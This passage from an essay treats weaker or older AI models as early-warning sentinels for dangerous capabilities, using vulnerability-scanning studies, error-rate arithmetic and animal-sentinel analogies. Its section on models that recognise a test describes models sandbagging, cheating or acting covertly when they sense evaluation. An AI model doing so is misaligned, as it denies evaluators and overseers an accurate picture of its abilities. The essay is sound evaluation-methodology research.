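AISLE responded with a scanner that examines whole codebases. Fort's *System Over Model* describes how it works. A cheap model first writes a briefing on each file, a second request has a model look for flaws, and several rounds of review are meant to remove false findings. Given the whole FreeBSD file (1,653 lines of code), six models found the flaw in 13 of 18 runs. The scanner's instructions were designed for common flaws of this kind, which probably explains much of its advantage over Semgrep's simple request. AISLE then scanned about 35,000 files of FreeBSD's core software and found several real bugs, some of which FreeBSD's developers have confirmed. This scan, a similar one of OpenBSD and all the comparisons cost less than $100 in total.

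Vidoc Security's *We reproduced Anthropic's Mythos findings with public models* reports comparable results for larger models. Opus 4.6 reproduced the published findings exactly for three of five pieces of software, and GPT-5.4 did so for two. Vidoc is also a security company, so all three tests come from firms with an interest in the outcome.

### False alarms

A model that reports flaws in all code will be right whenever the code is faulty. After Fort's first article, a reader pointed out that the smallest gpt-oss model still reported the FreeBSD flaw after developers had fixed it. AISLE then tested six models three times each on both versions. The models found the flaw in all 18 runs on the faulty code, but they also reported a flaw in 12 of the 18 runs on the repaired code. The smallest gpt-oss model was wrong about the repaired code every time, so its correct answers about the faulty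 code didn't show that it could tell the two apart.

The scanner's rounds of review helped the same model, which correctly avoided reporting the repaired flaw in all three runs and found the original flaw in two of three. Across six models, there was one false alarm in 18 runs. But AISLE counted only false reports of this particular flaw, not other false alarms in the file. In the full scan of FreeBSD, hundreds of findings survived the automatic review, and AISLE examined the 30 to 40 that ranked highest. The share of real flaws among the rest is unknown.

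Other evidence about Mythos Preview is also incomplete. Help Net Security's *Most of the bugs Claude Mythos found have never been checked* reports that outside firms reviewed 1,900 of its 23,019 candidate flaws and found that 90.8% were real, but those 1,900 may not be typical of the other 21,119. Schneier on Security's *Mythos and Cybersecurity* similarly argues that we can't tell whether the examples Anthropic chose to show are representative without knowing the false-alarm rate of the unfiltered output.

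Even if the small models had recognised every flaw, that would have been weak evidence about Mythos Preview's new ability, because Opus 4.6 could already find flaws and Mythos Preview differed from it mainly in how well it exploited them. AISLE asked the small models to describe how an attack might work, but did not give them tools to build one. Fort accepts that exploitation may depend more on frontier models.

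Lee and Brumley's results suggest that, at least in this test, the choice of model mattered much more for building exploits than the software around it. When they replaced their standard software with OpenAI's own coding agent, GPT-5.5 managed to run its own code by exploiting one of the 41 flaws, up from none. Mythos Preview did so with 18 flaws using the standard software.

### Scoring the two kinds of sentinel

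| Criterion | Opus 4.6 | Small outside models |
|---|---|---|
| Measurable response | Good if testers count partial success, weak if they count only full exploits | Good for recognising flaws, but AISLE did not test exploitation |
| Greater susceptibility or exposure | No | No, though isolating the code partly compensated |
| Overlapping inputs | Same developer, but without the later research advances | Different developers and largely unknown training data |
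| Ease of handling | Good: publicly available, and about $4,000 for the test | Very good: under $100 for all of AISLE's scans and comparisons |

Opus 4.6 was the better sentinel because it showed the dangerous ability itself, if only rarely. The small models were cheaper, but their results would have been about as alarming for Opus 4.6 as for Mythos Preview, so they could not have revealed the coming change. A better test would have given the small models tools, asked them to gain partial control of a program, and provided as much help as they needed to succeed sometimes. Nobody has shown that the amount of help needed would have fallen steadily enough to predict Mythos Preview's ability.

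Small models can also outperform larger ones on tasks that matter less for the warning. Semgrep's *We benchmarked A LOT of models, here’s how they compare to Mythos* tested one class of flaw, in which a website lets users reach other people's data. Mythos came 15th of 17 in the share of known flaws it found, behind an open-weight model, although Semgrep graded it by a different method from the rest. A tester who relied on this class of flaw would have had no reason to expect a jump in browser exploits.

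The Firefox test will become less suitable for comparing generations as its flaws become better known. Carlini and colleagues noticed that Mythos Preview, when asked to exploit known flaws in Linux, sometimes referred to published explanations of how to do so. Anthropic was still using the Firefox test for Claude Mythos 5.1, when at least one of the exploits had been public for months. If a new model has read such explanations and its predecessor has not, they may account for part of any improvement. Testers can avoid this by giving both models flaws that nobody has described publicly.

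## Reading an alarm and reading silence

A developer can use a forecast to estimate when the target will cross the threshold, but it also has to decide how much a single result should change its plans. That depends on two rates. The *true-alarm rate* is how often the sentinel responds when the target will cross the threshold, and the *false-alarm rate* is how often it responds when the target will not.

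Suppose a developer initially puts the chance that its next model will cross a threshold at 20%, and its sentinel has a true-alarm rate of 70% and a false-alarm rate of 10%. In 100 such cases, the next model would cross the threshold in 20, and the sentinel would raise an alarm in 14 of those. It would also raise an alarm in 8 of the other 80. Of the 22 alarms, 14 would be true, so an alarm raises the chance of crossing to about 64%. The sentinel would stay silent in the remaining 78 cases, and the next model would cross the threshold in 6 of them, so silence lowers the chance to about 8%.

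If the true-alarm rate is only 40%, an alarm still raises the chance from 20% to 50%, but silence lowers it only to 14%. Silence alone would lower it to 1% only if the true-alarm rate were about 96%. A weak sentinel's silence therefore cannot support a claim that the target is safe, although its alarms may still deserve attention.

Whether a result should change a decision also depends on costs. If safeguards prepared in advance would prevent all the harm, then at a 20% chance of crossing, preparing them is worthwhile when the harm would cost more than five times as much as the preparation. The required ratio falls to 1.6 after an alarm from the better sentinel and rises to 13 after silence. If the harm would cost 100 times as much, the developer should prepare the safeguards whether or not the sentinel raises an alarm. The sentinel could then affect only more expensive decisions, such as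 whether to pause a training run.

West Nile virus provides examples of both kinds of error. In 1999, according to *Crow deaths as a sentinel surveillance system for West Nile virus*, investigators found infected dead birds in two counties of Connecticut and 16 of New Jersey, but neither state reported a human case. Some of the birds may have caught the virus elsewhere and flown in. In New York that year, 62 people fell ill. *Dead bird surveillance as an early warning system for West Nile virus* (2001) reports that laboratories found no infected bird from before the first patients' symptoms, even when they later tested birds collected earlier. Yet sightings of dead crows had increased in June, about two months before those symptoms, so the deaths may have been a warning that the laboratory tests missed.

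### A different sentinel for each hazard

An animal can be a good sentinel for one disease and useless for another. Rabinowitz, Gordon and colleagues (2006), in *Animals as Sentinels of Bioterrorism Agents*, reviewed the evidence on whether animals would give early warning of a biological attack on people. They concluded that sheep and cattle could give early warning of anthrax, but dogs and pigs could not. A healthy dog is therefore poor evidence that anthrax is absent. Cats might give early warning of plague, but they found no animal that would do so for botulism or the bacterial disease tularaemia.

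The case for sheep and cattle as sentinels comes largely from an accidental release of anthrax by a Soviet military laboratory in Sverdlovsk in 1979. The human cases occurred within 4 kilometres of the laboratory, but livestock died in six villages up to 50 kilometres away, where nobody fell ill. At one place where animals died, the estimated dose was less than a tenth of what people near the laboratory received. The animals may have been more susceptible, or they may have spent longer outdoors. It is unclear whether they reacted sooner, because people began to fall ill after two days and livestock began to die after three. Rabinowitz and colleagues rated the evidence for early warning across all the diseases "fair" at best.

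The right animal also depends on what it is meant to detect. Dogs are poor at warning of an anthrax attack, but they may reveal spores left in the soil afterwards. One Labrador caught anthrax after hunting in a freshly ploughed field.

A developer needs separate sentinels, with separate error rates, for cyber, biological and AI-research capabilities. For cyberattacks, a good candidate is the previous generation or a checkpoint of the target model, tested with full tools and given credit for partial success. Silence from a model that cannot yet operate the tools is little evidence that the target lacks the capability. Finding flaws and exploiting them may also need separate tests, because the Claude models of 2026 differed much more at exploiting flaws than at finding them.

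For biological weapons, a small model's usefulness as a sentinel depends heavily on its training data. A small model trained on the same text as the target model and then fine-tuned may give early warning. However, its silence may be a false negative if its text was filtered differently. Its alarms also need careful interpretation, because a model can answer examination questions correctly without being much help in a laboratory.

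AI research is probably the hardest of the three to monitor with a small model. The work takes long sequences of decisions and a lot of computing power, and a small model may fail at an early step for reasons unrelated to research ability. The developer's best existing model, working on real research tasks, is a more plausible sentinel. Even its silence would be hard to interpret if the tester gave it much less computing power than the developer's researchers use.

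### Panels of sentinels

The Protivin brewery in the Czech Republic monitors its water with crayfish. Atlas Obscura's *A Czech Brewery’s Newest Employees Are 5 Crayfish* describes five animals with infrared sensors on their backs, in a tank that receives some of the brewery's water. In *Crayfish staff help Czech brewery keep its water as pure as can be* (Hanrahan, 2017), the head brewer says that if three or more crayfish start moving or their pulse changes, the water has changed. The brewery has the result within three minutes. One crayfish may become restless for reasons unrelated to the water, but three of the five are unlikely to do so at the same time by chance.

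A panel of models could work the same way, but its value depends on the rule and on how good its members are. The following figures assume five sentinels that err independently, each with a false-alarm rate of 10%, and an initial 20% chance that the target will cross.

| Each member's true-alarm rate | Rule | Panel's true-alarm rate | Panel's false-alarm rate | Chance after an alarm | Chance after silence |
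|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 70% | Three of five | 84% | 0.9% | 96% | 4% |
| 70% | Any one | 99.8% | 41% | 38% | 0.1% |
| 40% | Three of five | 32% | 0.9% | 90% | 15% |
| 40% | Any one | 92% | 41% | 36% | 3% |

The brewery's rule makes alarms much more reliable. But if each member misses more crossings than it catches, the panel misses even more, and its silence is no better evidence than one member's that no crossing has occurred. A tester who has weak sentinels and wants their silence to be informative has to respond to any single alarm and accept that many will be false.

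It is optimistic to assume that AI models are independent. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that when two models both get a question wrong, they often choose the same wrong answer. Agreement was higher between models with the same developer, the same architecture or similar sizes, and between more accurate models. Two models from different companies, with no publicly stated connection, chose the same answer on more than 99.8% of the questions that both got wrong. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) found that models' mistakes become more similar as their capabilities grow.

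*The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) measured this in forecasting. Across 568 questions, the errors of three companies' models had an average correlation of 0.77, compared with 0.1 to 0.3 for human forecasters. Averaging *n* forecasts whose errors have correlation *r* is worth about

*n* / (1 + (*n* − 1) × *r*)

independent forecasts, so the three models were worth about 1.2. Three people with a correlation of 0.2 would be worth 2.1.

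A majority can also outvote the one model that is right. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), the majority answer of 15 models was correct on 84.3% of questions, while the best single model scored 90.5%. At least one of the 15 was right on 98.4%. In a legal quiz, nobody can tell which model to believe without already knowing the answer, but a computer can check whether a software exploit works. Someone testing for exploits should therefore not let four failures overrule one confirmed success.

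These studies measured wrong answers to ordinary questions. Sentinels' failures to signal dangerous capabilities might be less correlated, but models trained on similar data may well share gaps in what they have learned. If all five models on a panel lack the same material, silence from all five is no stronger evidence than silence from one.

*Continuous Noninvasive Measuring of Crayfish Cardiac and Behavioral Activities* (2019), by the system's developers, advises choosing crayfish of similar size and heart rate. That makes their responses easier to compare, but presumably none of them would respond to a pollutant that does not affect crayfish. The models in a panel should instead differ in developer, training data and the method used to make them sensitive. The panel can also include other kinds of evidence, such as a search of the target's training text. When Atlas Obscura described the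 crayfish system, it was still experimental and the brewery also tested its water in a laboratory. *Searching for the proverbial needle in a haystack* similarly recommends combining several sources for mosquito-borne viruses, including weather data, mosquito surveys and reports of illness.

### Models that recognise a test

A stronger target may also differ in kind from its sentinel, because it may recognise a test and behave differently. *EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) notes that this can distort a capability test in either direction. A model may deliberately do badly, which hides an ability, or use its knowledge of the test to cheat, which exaggerates one.

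Researchers disagree about whether larger models recognise tests better. One way to study this is to look for a pattern in a model's internal activity that separates tests from ordinary use. The usual score is 0.5 if the pattern does no better than chance and 1 if it separates them perfectly. *Evaluation Awareness Scales Predictably in Open-Weights Large Language Models* (2025) reported that this score rose steadily with size across 15 models with 0.27 billion to 70 billion parameters. It left out the Qwen family, whose results did not fit the trend.

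*Representational Depth of Evaluation Awareness Shifts With Scale in Open-Weight Language Models* (Manek, 2026) tested 11 models from three families, including six sizes of Qwen 2.5, and found that evaluation awareness did not generally rise with size. In the Qwen models, the score rose from 0.71 at 0.5 billion parameters to 0.79 at 3 billion, fell to 0.69 at 7 billion and then partly recovered. In Gemma 2, it fell from 0.76 at 2 billion to 0.59 at 27 billion. When Manek asked the Gemma models directly whether a text came from a test, the smallest was right 77% of the time and the largest 51%, about the same as guessing.

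The evidence that newer models recognise tests better is more consistent. Li and colleagues showed 12 models a mixture of tests and real conversations and asked which were which. In each of the three families of closed models, the newest did best. On the same 0.5 to 1 scale, scores ran from 0.76 to 0.89 for Anthropic's models, 0.78 to 0.83 for OpenAI's and 0.76 to 0.87 for Google's. Anthropic's oldest model in the comparison was also its smallest, so size may explain part of the rise in Anthropic's series. Rewording the questions could change a model's score by up to 0.08, more than the whole rise in OpenAI's series.

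A model may detect a test without its answers showing it. In *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models*, Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau (2026) found an internal signal of this detection in all six open models they studied, but at least 93.9% of each model's answers gave no sign of it. In the one family whose training stages they could compare, the signal was present after pretraining and grew stronger with fine-tuning. Searching a sentinel's answers for remarks about being tested will therefore miss most cases in which the model may have detected a test.

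Recognising a test matters only if it changes what the model does, and the findings on whether it does conflict. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) summarises several experiments. In one, strengthening or weakening models' internal sense of being tested changed their safety-related behaviour, but the size and direction of the change differed between models. In another, adding or removing thoughts about being tested changed how often models acted covertly. A third found at most small effects on the answers of open-weight models. The concern has nevertheless affected practice. Heidari and colleagues recount that an outside evaluator declined to give an assessment of one frontier model's alignment because the model so often mentioned being tested.

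A smaller model therefore can't be relied on to show its abilities more fully than a larger one. An older model may do so, since it is probably worse at recognising tests, but its results show only its own abilities. They are most useful as a check on the target. If a newer, generally stronger model scores below its sentinel on the same hacking test, the tester should suspect that it is refusing, lacks a working tool or is holding back. Fine-tuning the target on the task may then recover the missing ability. This check will find nothing if both models hold back.

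### After an alarm

Developers of the crayfish system point out that the animals can warn of a change within seconds but cannot identify the substance responsible, so the brewery still has to analyse the water. A sentinel model's alarm should likewise start an investigation, and the AI developer should decide beforehand which work stops in the meantime.

The tester should start with the easiest checks: inspecting the successful attempts for marking errors, repeating the test with new tasks, and looking for anything that helped the sentinel but will not be available to the target. If the alarm still seems valid, the developer can test a second sentinel with different training data, then a checkpoint of the target on an isolated system. Work on safeguards should begin alongside these checks if it will take longer than they do.

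One reassuring result should not cancel an alarm. With the error rates of the first example, an alarm raises the chance of crossing from 20% to 64%. If a second, independent sentinel with the same error rates also responds, the chance rises to 92%. If the second stays silent, the chance falls to 37%, still nearly twice the original 20%. A developer that repeated tests until one came out negative and then resumed its original plan would be ignoring most of its evidence.

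### Replacing a sentinel

Some sentinels stop working once they have responded. *Antecedent Avian Immunity Limits Tangential Transmission of West Nile Virus to Humans* describes flocks of ten chickens in Los Angeles, from which investigators took blood every two weeks. Once five or more birds in a flock had developed antibodies, they replaced chickens in that flock. A model that already passes most of a test likewise cannot signal further progress. The tester then needs harder tasks, or a weaker sentinel if the question is when weaker models will gain the ability.

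A developer should also replace or recalibrate a sentinel when the test's answers become public or when the target's training changes substantially, for example through a new data filter or a new kind of reinforcement learning. Running the old and new sentinels on the same tasks for one generation would show how their results correspond.

A signal can become more or less informative even when nothing has obviously changed. *Assessment of methods for prediction of human West Nile virus (WNV) disease* (Veksler, Eidson and Zurbenko, 2009) compared infected dead birds with human cases in New York State, outside New York City. Its signal combined the share of tested birds that had the virus with the density of the human population, and it preceded human illness by about two weeks. In 2003, people in counties with a strong signal were four to five times as likely to fall ill as people elsewhere.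 In 2002, they were about 1.5 times as likely, a difference that could have been due to chance. All five patients in the 2001 analysis lived in counties with a signal, but five were too few to establish a relationship.

Blondet, Mouanda Sounda and colleagues (2025), in *Sentinels tracking viruses in various ecosystems*, likewise argue that researchers must check whether a sentinel remains representative in different places and over time. For models, that means rechecking the error rates for each model family and after each major change in training.

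### Keeping a record

Biologists have many examples of sentinels but few measured error rates. In *Linkages between animal and human health sentinel data*, Scotch, Odofin and Rabinowitz (2009) examined 465 studies and found that only 6% used animal data to estimate human risk quantitatively. More than half simply described illness in both animals and people. AI developers could avoid this gap by recording each forecast in a form they can score later.

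Before each test, the developer should record the target model, the threshold, its estimate of the chance that the target will cross that threshold, and the result that will count as an alarm. Recording the target matters because the same result can be a true alarm about one model and a false alarm about another, as Opus 4.6's two Firefox exploits probably were. The developer should also record the versions of the sentinel and the test, the tools, the number of attempts and any known differences in training. Later, it should add what the target could do and whether the alarm prompted changes to the target's training. If the training was changed because of the alarm and the target stayed below the threshold, the outcome should count as unknown.

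The developer must also test target models as thoroughly when the sentinel raises no alarm as when it does. Otherwise the record will contain true and false alarms but few of the misses, and the sentinel will look better than it is.

Such a record will remain short for years. Suppose a developer has followed 20 targets, of which four crossed the threshold, and the sentinel warned of three. Its true-alarm rate appears to be 75%, but the 95% interval runs from 19% to 99%. If it also responded to two of the 16 targets that did not cross, its false-alarm rate appears to be 12.5%, with an interval from 2% to 38%. The developer would need about 80 crossings without a miss to show with 95% confidence that a sentinel has the 96% true-alarm rate needed in the first example.

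Developers can collect evidence faster by testing pairs of older models whose abilities they already know, and by using lower thresholds or harmless tasks. They could also share results with one another. But 50 tasks tested on the same two models are not 50 independent trials, because one difference in training may affect them all. Error rates for harmless tasks may also differ from those for dangerous tasks, so developers should record the two separately.
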